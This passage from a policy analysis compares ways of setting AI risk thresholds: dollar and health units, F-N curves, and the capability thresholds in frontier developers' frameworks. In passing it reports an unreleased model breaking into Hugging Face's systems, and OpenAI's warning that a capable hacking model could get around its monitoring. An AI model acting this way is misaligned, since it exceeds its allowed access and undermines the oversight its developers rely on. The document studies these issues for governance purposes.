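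A more basic weakness is that the method treats the number of attackers as independent of their success rate, although more criminals would presumably try if attacks worked more often. In the example above, if the higher success rate also attracted twice as many groups, the loss would be $800 million instead of $400 million. Defenders would also react, and that might reduce the loss. A regulator could instead ask experts to estimate the total loss with these reactions included. That might well be more accurate, but it would be harder to see why the experts disagreed.

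GovAI's own work on cyberattacks also uses dollars. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) sets a baseline for losses from cybercrime and describes how much AI would have to help criminals to add $1 billion or $10 billion to those losses. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers self-spreading software that destroys data, like NotPetya. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the advanced exploits such a worm needs, the extra damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. In a small survey, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed this capability became widely available.

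GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, which lists its reports, uses yet another unit when it describes a catastrophic attack on the American power grid as a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week.

To compare deaths with dollars, Righetti still needs a dollar value for each death. He multiplies the 12,000 additional deaths in his AI scenario by $8.75 million, a value based on one from the American disaster agency FEMA, and gets about $100 billion a year. If AI-enabled worms added $10 billion a year in losses, the biological risk would be larger as long as a death was valued at more than about $830,000, which few people would dispute. But Righetti's ranges are wide enough that AI might add only 1,000 deaths a year, and then a death would have to be valued at more than $10 million for the biological risk to be larger. A regulator could learn more by narrowing the estimate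 of deaths than by arguing about the value of a life.

### What a health unit leaves out

The survey of AI experts by Saeri and colleagues used a severity scale covering ten areas of harm. Only one of them, physical harm, is mainly about death and injury. The others include financial loss, privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. A health unit can reach into some of these areas, but often only through side effects:

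| Domain | What a health unit can count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Deaths, illness and lasting disability | Economic damage and lost schooling |
| Cyberattacks | Deaths and injuries when hospitals or power supplies fail | Theft and business losses |
| Elections | Deaths from later violence or bad policy, if anyone can trace them | The loss of a fair vote |
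| Rights and privacy | Any illness that results | The violation itself |
| Loss of control | Deaths and injuries | People's permanent loss of power over their own future |

Counting only deaths would make the invented developer's choice of safeguard too easy. A regulator would credit the biological safeguard with preventing five deaths a year and treat the other two as worthless, because the cyberattack steals money and the corrupted election kills nobody directly.

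The regulator could convert the money into health by estimating how much health it could buy. If a health system can prevent one DALY for $50,000, the $50 million that the cyber safeguard saves could prevent 1,000 DALYs. The biological safeguard prevents only 200, assuming each victim would have lived another 40 years, so the cyber safeguard now looks better. The two are equal at $250,000 per DALY, which over 40 years is $10 million per death, the same rate at which they were equal before. Measuring everything in health therefore still requires an exchange rate between health and money, and it provides no rate for the election.

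An AI-caused pandemic could kill so many people that the omitted harms would hardly matter, but this may not be true of AI risks as a whole. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave AI-driven concentration of power an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, against 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards in place, the figures were 11% and 12%. The experts could have had deaths in mind in either case, so the survey doesn't show how much of the danger a health unit would miss, but it does suggest that a regulator shouldn't assume the missing part is small.

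The same survey shows how a harm that doesn't fit the scale can look unimportant. None of the ten areas covered harm to AI systems themselves, so the researchers told experts rating that risk to adapt the column on civil rights. The experts found this difficult and gave the risk low ratings. The researchers left those ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to read them as a judgement that the risk was unimportant. A safety budget based on DALYs could make harm to elections look unimportant in the same way, but it would not include such a warning.

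Leaving these harms out would therefore bias spending towards causes of death that researchers can model. The bias may start before anyone sets a budget. SaferAI began with cyberattacks partly because they are fairly easy to measure, and a regulator will find it easier to act on a risk that somebody has already modelled.

A health unit is still the best choice for comparing safeguards against biological weapons, chemical weapons and dangerous medical software, where most of the harm is to people's health. Expected deaths will usually be enough, but DALYs are worth the extra argument when many victims would survive with injuries or when victims' ages differ greatly. The unit also works for deaths from loss of control, though their probabilities are much harder to estimate.

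For harms whose severity is hard to quantify, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests a probability limit like those discussed earlier, but for a scenario described in words. Its example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A similar limit could cover corrupted elections, but the regulator would still have to decide how much to spend on meeting it and how much on preventing deaths.

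## How can rare events that kill many people be limited?

Expected deaths give no extra weight to large disasters. Safety engineers who worry about large accidents therefore distinguish individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the risk of harm to a whole population, especially from accidents that kill many people at once.

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online textbook, describes a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. A buyer might well accept that risk. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the fault kills one person every hundred years on average. If it sells 10 million, the fault kills 100 people a year and there may be a public outcry, although no individual's risk has changed.

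The hypothetical developer's biological event stays within limits on individual risk because it adds so little to any one person's chance of dying. Because of such risks, some regulators have also limited how often accidents of each size may happen.

### Drawing an F-N curve

An F-N curve shows, for each number N, how often to expect events that kill at least N people. Suppose the developer's models could also help someone attack a hospital's computers and kill 20 patients, or carry out a chemical attack that kills 100 people.

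| Scenario | Deaths | Chance per year | Chance per year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on hospital computers | 20 | 1% | 1.11% |
| Chemical attack | 100 | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Biological event | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The last column adds up the chances one at a time, starting with the deadliest event and working upwards. (Strictly, the curve uses frequencies, but for rare events these are almost the same as probabilities.) The curve is at 1.11% up to 20 deaths, 0.11% from there to 100 deaths, and 0.01% from there to 100,000 deaths.

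The regulator draws a criterion line on the same graph, and the developer fails if its curve rises above the line anywhere. The usual formula for the line is:

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and a is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that a single possible accident has the same expected deaths anywhere on such a line. With a slope of 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer, so the rule is stricter about one large disaster than about many small accidents with the same total deaths. Engineers call this risk aversion, or disaster aversion.

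### The British and Dutch limits

HSE proposes that the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the British government's judgement about one place, Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed the risk, and after the companies had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

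HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, said that Britain had adopted no other criterion for societal risk and that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. To judge accidents that would kill more or fewer than 50 people, the guidance assumed a line with a slope of 1 through the 50-death point.

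For hazardous sites, the Dutch limit on the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people is 0.001/N² a year. This allows an accident that kills ten or more people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more once in 10 million. *Safety Standards* traces the Dutch policy to a series of industrial accidents, but fear of accidents that had not happened also played a part. In 1975, a proposal to let liquefied natural gas tankers into Rotterdam harbour led to predictions of explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, these predictions created pressure to quantify the danger.

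The Dutch line was never a hard legal limit either. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local authorities, describes it as an orienting value from which municipalities had some freedom to depart. By contrast, the limit on individual risk was a legal norm. The briefing also reports that an official evaluation found the F-N curve did not match how politicians and residents thought about risk.

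The Netherlands replaced it on 1 January 2024, according to Post (2023) in *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*. Planners now use "attention areas", which mark where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Authorities must still consider the chance of an accident killing ten or more people, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), but the law no longer prescribes a curve.

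### Testing the biological event

The table shows the highest yearly chance that each line allows. The middle column keeps the British 50-death point but uses a slope of 2.

| Deaths in one event | British point, slope 1 | British point, slope 2 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |
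| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

On its own, the biological event passes HSE's published criterion. Its chance of 1 in 10,000 is below the limit of 1 in 5,000, and the same limit applies to 100,000 deaths as to 50. The event fails only when someone extends the criterion into a line. It is then 1,000 times too likely with a slope of 1, and a billion times too likely under the Dutch line.

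At 100,000 deaths, the Dutch limit is a million times stricter than the British limit with a slope of 1. At one death, the Dutch limit is ten times stricter, and its steeper slope accounts for the remaining factor of 100,000.

The developer could conceivably meet the limit of 1 in 10 million by adding safeguards that stop all but one in 1,000 of the remaining biological events. The three safeguards in the earlier example of common-mode failure, which all fail together about once in 1,000 times, would be about good enough if they were also independent of the developer's existing safeguards. Nobody could show that a developer had met the Dutch limit, which allows one event in a period about 700 times the age of the universe.

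These calculations apply both lines far outside their intended use. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium. A biological attack using an AI model is much less like a chemical plant accident than either of these, and it could kill 2,000 times as many people as the accident in HSE's criterion.

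The estimates are also unreliable. *Introduction of the concept of risk* reports that research teams' calculations of industrial risk varied by orders of magnitude. Dutch officials responded by standardising the method. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports that they considered comparable results more important than absolutely correct ones. A standard method would help an AI regulator compare two developers, but it couldn't establish that either had reduced its risk to 1 in 10 million.

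### How much worse is one large disaster?

An earlier Danish study recommended a line with the same slope as the Dutch one but ten times stricter. Its reasons were that large accidents place an extra burden on a community, that a slope of 2 matches the accident record, and that well-run plants can meet the limit. The accident record is a weak reason because it shows how often large accidents happen rather than how bad they are. The extra burden is a better reason. If 100,000 people fell ill at once, hospitals could not treat them all, and some would die who would have survived a smaller outbreak.

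But a slope of 2 gives absurd results for very large disasters. Some people might accept that an accident that kills ten people is equivalent to 100 accidents that kill one person each. But by the same rule, an event that kills 100,000 people is equivalent to 10 billion single deaths, more than the number of people alive. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE noted that researchers had questioned such mathematical aversion to large accidents, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead.

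An AI regulator would do better to start with a slope of 1 and state any extra weight openly. For example, it could count each death as three in any event that kills more than 10,000 people. The limit for the biological event would then be 1 in 30 million. People can debate whether three is the right number more easily than they can debate an exponent.

### The inconsistency in criterion lines

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that FN-criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj (2023) set out the proof with a simple example in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. If two systems are each exactly at their limits, the two together should be exactly at their combined limit.

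Suppose the line is 1/N, and two companies each have one possible accident. The first company's accident kills ten people and happens 0.1 times a year on average. The other's kills 100 and happens 0.01 times a year. Both companies are exactly on the line, and each causes one expected death a year. If they merge and the regulator adds their allowances together, the new line is 2/N:

| Accident size | Merged company's frequency | Combined limit | Share of limit used |
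|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more deaths | 0.11 a year | 0.2 a year | 55% |
| 100 or more deaths | 0.01 a year | 0.02 a year | 50% |

The merged company now seems well within its limit, although its risks have not changed. Two companies that were each 80% over their limits could merge and comply without making anyone safer. Keeping the old line of 1/N would not help, because the merged company would fail even though both companies passed separately.

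The inconsistency arises because the test result depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. Very different risks can therefore get the same result. Under the British line with a slope of 1, a site whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people would be exactly at the limit if it caused 0.01 expected deaths a year. A site whose curve followed the line from one death to 1,000 would also be exactly at the limit, but it would cause about 0.075 expected deaths a year, more than seven times as many.

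Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a weighted total. The regulator decides how bad an accident of each size is, multiplies that by how often accidents of that size happen, and adds the results. If badness is just the number of deaths, the merged company scores 2 against a limit of 2, as it should. The regulator can still give disasters extra weight by counting an accident with 100 deaths as more than ten times as bad as one with ten.

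Defenders of the lines make modest claims. HSE conceded that the method had drawbacks, but found it helpful "in the absence of much else" if people used it sensibly. *Societal risk criteria*, by the engineering consultancy TÜV Rheinland, says the graph shows clearly how the frequency of accidents relates to their size, and that a steep line favours designs with less potential for large disasters. It also acknowledges that regulators' criteria vary widely.

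These replies are reasonable when officials use a line only as a prompt to look more closely, as they did in Britain and the Netherlands. They would be much less convincing if an AI law made the line binding, because companies could then reorganise themselves to pass. A regulator should ask developers for the curve, because it shows whether ten expected deaths a year come from many small accidents or one possible pandemic. But it should base any binding limit on the weighted total.

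### What the curve includes

Deaths from every domain can go on one curve without anyone deciding what a death is worth in dollars. Together, the hospital attack, the chemical attack and the biological event give the developer a 0.11% yearly chance of an event that kills at least 50 people, which is 5.5 times HSE's limit. A regulator that looked only at the biological event would have found no breach.

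Like a count of expected deaths, the curve leaves out the $5 billion cyberattack, the corrupted election and all non-fatal injuries. A regulator could draw another curve for financial losses, but it would then be setting separate limits again. Even deaths may not be fully comparable. HSE notes that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's, or for deaths from especially dreaded causes such as cancer.

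### One model, one company or the whole industry?

HSE applies its criterion to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units one company controls on a site or an entire pipeline. A company therefore can't get a second allowance by dividing its plant in two. The Dutch calculated the risk from transport routes per kilometre, so a longer route could carry more total risk.

Like the Dutch transport rule, a limit on each AI model would not cap the total risk. If every model could add a 1-in-10-million chance of a biological catastrophe, 1,000 models could together add about 1 in 10,000. A limit on each company would stop a developer from increasing its allowance by releasing more models, but the total allowed risk would still grow as new companies entered the market.

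Dutch flood-defence advisers proposed setting a national limit and dividing it among sites. According to TU Delft, their formula adds the expected number of deaths a year to three times the standard deviation, which is large for rare disasters. For hazards like chemical plants, the national result must not exceed three. Dividing this limit among 1,000 independent sites gives almost exactly the Dutch line of 0.001/N². With five AI developers instead of 1,000 sites, each developer's limit would be 0.2/N², or 1 in 50 billion for an event that kills 100,000 people.

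That calculation assumes the developers' disasters are independent. If a shared flaw caused all five disasters at once, 500,000 people would die, and the chance of that happening would have to be below 1 in 250 billion. The number of developers therefore matters less than whether their models can fail for the same reason.

Many developers assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers use different baselines and that these can shift, so total risk could rise unnoticed. For example, if each company compares its new model with models already on the market, every release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

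The best baseline for an industry-wide limit is a world without advanced AI. A baseline is needed because the existing risk may already be far above the line. Righetti's bioterrorism model, described earlier, estimates a 0.15% yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic without further help from AI, and 2.5 million deaths if one occurs. The British line with a slope of 1 would allow an event of that size only once in 250 million years. No AI developer could bring the world's risk below that limit, but a regulator could still restrict how much risk the industry adds.

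The regulator would then have to divide the allowance among companies. Equal shares would be simple but not necessarily sensible. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on risk regulation, argues that criteria for societal risk should differ where reducing risk costs much more or less than average. A developer that could cheaply protect its models should therefore get a smaller share, which would give it an incentive to exaggerate its costs.

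### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues come close to proposing a criterion line for AI. They explain that a risk threshold can consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity, which is what a criterion line provides. In their example, AI must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points, but they don't give values for X and Y. They argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set such numbers.

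Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD held a workshop on AI thresholds at the AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's account, some experts there said it is hard to set the kind of probability limits used for reactors and aircraft, because AI systems change constantly, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

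The reply is a fair argument for starting the discussion, but nuclear engineers could at least estimate how often pumps and valves failed. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI model's safeguards would fail against a determined terrorist. Evaluators can test a model's capabilities more reliably than they can estimate a 1-in-10-million chance of catastrophe, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards.

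## Do separate capability thresholds for each domain avoid the problem?

A capability threshold pairs an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, with the safeguards a developer needs once a model has that ability. This approach relies on the fact that testers can find out whether a model helps, for example, a biology student grow a virus without having to estimate how many people the virus would kill.

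Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company runs automated tests before releasing a model. It tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, since attackers may find ways around refusals. If the scores pass a level that OpenAI chose beforehand, an internal committee can declare that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper evidence such as laboratory studies. Staff then write a report on the safeguards. The committee recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's leaders decide whether to release the model.

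The first stage needs no loss figure, because a model has either crossed the threshold or not, and nobody has to add, average or convert anything. The second stage is harder to do without one. To decide whether safeguards are good enough, the committee has to judge how much risk remains, which requires some idea of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

### Four frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also starts from capability thresholds. So do Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

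| Framework | Domains | Example of a trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as existing ones |
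| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "Critical" for cyberattacks: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | The model can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Protect the model's weights better and make a safety case before release |
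| EU Code, July 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Each developer defines its own measurable tiers | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |

OpenAI also has a lower "High" threshold in each domain. A model that reaches it for weapons or cyberattacks needs safeguards before release.

Companies set different thresholds even within one domain. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of it. The pace criterion in OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose AI tripled the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's pace criterion.

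Anthropic and OpenAI also plan different responses. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. OpenAI would halt development at its nearest equivalent threshold.

### What happens when a model reaches the line

OpenAI's cyber threshold had its first serious test in August 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might be at the Critical level. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also expanded its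 monitoring, which now uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold helped slow OpenAI down at real cost, and nobody first had to estimate the losses from a cyberattack. But the 2025 framework listed no safeguards for a Critical model, so OpenAI decided which were sufficient after it had built one. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dates from 2023, and that models are now approaching or reaching the thresholds it described.

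Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, AI doesn't meet the threshold if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without it.

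*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what happened next. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing that decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic has not published all the forecasts behind the decision, so outsiders can't check them.

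A dispute over 1.97 versus 2 is still much narrower than a dispute over whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million. Capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds, but calling them "measurable" overstates how objective they are.

### The case for limiting risk itself

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies that set capability thresholds without estimating risk may tolerate far more danger in one domain than in another. For the invented developer, the biological event causes ten expected deaths a year and the chemical attack causes 0.1. If its model is just below the biological capability threshold and just above the chemical one, the developer has to buy chemical safeguards but not biological ones. If $40 million would halve either risk, it spends $800 million per death prevented and forgoes a biological safeguard that would prevent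 deaths for $8 million each.

The thresholds describe laboratory skills rather than deaths, so nobody would see the mistake by reading them. A risk threshold of one expected death a year in each domain would reveal it, because the chemical risk would fall below the threshold while the biological risk would exceed it and the developer would have to act.

This is a strong argument for comparing two kinds of weapon, since both kill people. It is weaker for comparing weapons with cyberattacks or corrupted elections, because nobody can tell whether limits in different units are equally strict.

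Equal limits don't guarantee sensible spending either. If preventing one more death cost $8 million in biology and $80 million in chemistry, a regulator that wanted to save the most lives would push the biological risk lower than the chemical one. To do that, it would need estimates of risk and cost. Koessler and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that a company could spend consistently by estimating its risks without ever setting a risk threshold.

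They see other advantages in risk thresholds. A company that sets an acceptable level of risk beforehand will find it harder to justify whatever risk a model carries once it has a valuable one. A risk threshold also lets developers look for cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a fixed list can lock in measures that turn out to work badly.

### Why companies can't yet rely on risk estimates

Their main objection to risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are poor. AI has caused few recorded disasters, so forecasters have to depend on models and expert judgement, and both are unreliable for rare catastrophes and for dangers nobody has thought of. Researchers don't have a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on terrorists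 and society's weak points.

A strict risk threshold would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking each to estimate only one step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. An assessor who sees one step can't easily steer the overall estimate. But small biases still multiply. If the overall probability is the product of the probabilities of five steps, and each assessor's estimate is 20% too low, the result is about a third of the true figure.

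### Using risk limits to set capability limits

Koessler and colleagues therefore propose a compromise. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and works out which level of ability would push the risk over that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which developers use day to day.

A regulator might decide that a model may add at most one expected death a year from the biological event, which kills 100,000 people. The model may then raise the event's yearly chance by at most 1 in 100,000. If analysts estimate that this chance rises by 1 in 500,000 for every percentage point the model adds to novices' success rate in the laboratory, the capability threshold is five percentage points. Testers can check whether a model exceeds the threshold by comparing the success rates of novices with and without it.

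The same risk model can be used to calculate how strong the safeguards must be. An AI system that raised novices' success rate by 50 percentage points would add a 1-in-10,000 chance of the event, so its safeguards would have to stop nine out of ten attacks.

If the analysts' estimate were ten times too high or too low, the right threshold would be 50 points or half a point. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to be only one input to capability thresholds, along with expert judgement and principles of safe design such as having backup safeguards. They also suggest that companies compare their models' estimated risk directly with the risk threshold, in case the capability threshold is in the wrong place. Exceeding the risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run more tests, rather than automatically stop work.

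The compromise seems right for any domain in which people can agree on a unit of harm. Analysts make the shaky calculation once, critics can examine it, and every developer faces the same threshold. Otherwise each developer would estimate its own probability of catastrophe while it had a product waiting for release. But to make capability thresholds consistent across all domains this way, a regulator must first make its risk thresholds consistent, which requires exchange rates between harms.

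### What separate lines leave out

Capability thresholds, like separate limits on harm, provide no total across domains. Abilities in different domains can also make one another more dangerous. OpenAI warns that a model good at hacking and able to work alone for long periods could get around the company's monitoring, which would weaken its control over every other risk. OpenAI's framework therefore requires a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches High or Critical in any domain. This is a sensible patch, but someone has to foresee each such interaction and write a rule for it.

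With separate thresholds, a company that exceeds the one for cyber risk also can't make up for it by cutting biological risk further. This is often a good thing, because protecting banks from cyberattacks does nothing for people who die in an epidemic. But the company must then spend its next $40 million on reducing cyber risk, even if the money would prevent far more harm in another domain.

A developer also gains nothing by staying well below a threshold. Under the five-point threshold, a model that raises novices' success by 4.9 points adds 0.98 expected deaths a year, and one that raises it by half a point adds 0.1, but neither needs safeguards. At 5.1 points, the expected deaths rise only to 1.02, but the developer must apply the full set of safeguards. OpenAI used to have "low" and "medium" levels below High, but dropped them because they had played no part in its work.

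The most serious gap is for harms that are not on the list. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but the 2025 version leaves it out. OpenAI's reasons are that many of the problems need society-wide action and that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria. The company now relies on other measures, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. That may be adequate for most propaganda. But both society and the developer may need to protect an election, and under this framework no level of persuasive ability would trigger stronger safeguards.

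OpenAI's criteria explain much of the gap. It tracks an ability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Its definition of severe harm counts only casualties and economic damage, so a corrupted election may not qualify. A slow loss of public trust might also not count as measurable or immediate. OpenAI didn't need a loss figure to apply its thresholds, but it used casualties and economic damage to help decide which domains would get a threshold.

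Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for elections, and the company says that its usage rules and other research cover risks outside the policy. DeepMind's framework and the EU Code both include harmful manipulation. Developers who follow the Code must also judge whether their overall risk is acceptable, but it gives them no common unit for doing so.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels, regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

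For automated research, Anthropic recommends much more for the industry than it plans to do itself. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, have AI search them for threats, pursue ambitious security projects and publish its findings for outside review. Its industry recommendation is that developers should make a strong argument that even their most privileged insiders, including chief executives, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Developers would probably also need security near the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, which is meant to protect against very capable attackers. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own, so meeting the threshold in November did not in itself oblige it to stop.

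Its main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Whether a pause does more harm than good depends on how much it changes what rivals do. If one developer adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and its rivals together add 3 in 10,000, a pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rivals' combined risk above 4 in 10,000. That could happen if customers and researchers moved to careless companies. Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

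The company also found that it couldn't specify tests and safeguards far in advance, and that fixed lists of controls were too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a strong argument.

Some commitments to delay remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will hold back its own until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold back such a model if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Since 2025, OpenAI has also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully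 increase the overall risk.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the new reports because they make Anthropic more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It concludes that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep.

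That preference is reasonable, but the old promise was useful even if Anthropic might have broken it. Employees and journalists could have pointed to the breach, whereas nobody can accuse a company of breaking a recommendation to its industry. OpenAI's slowdown in August also shows that a leading developer can hold back alone, at least for a few weeks, though OpenAI doesn't seem to think this is enough. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has called for thresholds that all leading developers would observe, because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. The proposal does not yet specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

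### Does the risk-benefit judgement bring the weighing back?

Anthropic's policy now requires each Risk Report to assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy gives no unit or weights for this judgement, and the reports rate many of the risks in words such as "low". The benefits may include medical research, economic growth and Anthropic's own safety work, while the risks include epidemics and loss of control over AI. Deciding that the benefits outweigh the risks, or the reverse, means comparing different kinds of value, even if no one states the weights.

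A decision to release a model, like a choice between safeguards, implies a limit on the missing price, that of a corrupted election. At $10 million per death, the invented developer's cyber and biological risks together cost $200 million a year. If its model brings society $2 billion in benefits a year, releasing it is justified only if the 1% chance of a corrupted election costs no more than the remaining $1.8 billion. Approving the release therefore implies that a corrupted election is no worse than losing $180 billion, even if nobody making the decision considered that figure.

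Anthropic could fairly reply that its old thresholds never avoided such judgements. Someone had to decide which risks were "acceptable", and choosing where to set a threshold already meant weighing safety against usefulness. But the old thresholds settled part of that trade-off before a particular model existed. The company now makes the new judgement when it has a model, knows what the model could earn and can see what its competitors are doing. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to persuade themselves that a risk is acceptable under these conditions.

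The policy partly protects against this. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

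Capability thresholds would work better if they triggered the weighing of harms against benefits instead of replacing it. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to publish its estimates of harm and benefit in each domain before going further, and a third party would decide whether those estimates were good enough. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments. The third party would still have to decide what benefits could justify a 1% chance of a corrupted election, but it would not be earning money from the model.

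## What can be done with severity tiers such as "low" and "high"?

When Anthropic calls the risk of a catastrophe "low", it is using a tier, which is a label with a place in an order but no stated distance from the labels above and below it. Severity tiers rank harms by size, while Anthropic's risk tiers also account for probability. Tiers need no unit, so a regulator could put a cyberattack, an epidemic and a corrupted election on the same list from "low" to "critical", but calculating with the labels causes problems.

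### Multiplying ranks

Many organisations combine probability and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with levels of probability along one side and levels of severity along the other. They often number the levels, multiply the two numbers for each risk and deal with the highest-scoring risks first.

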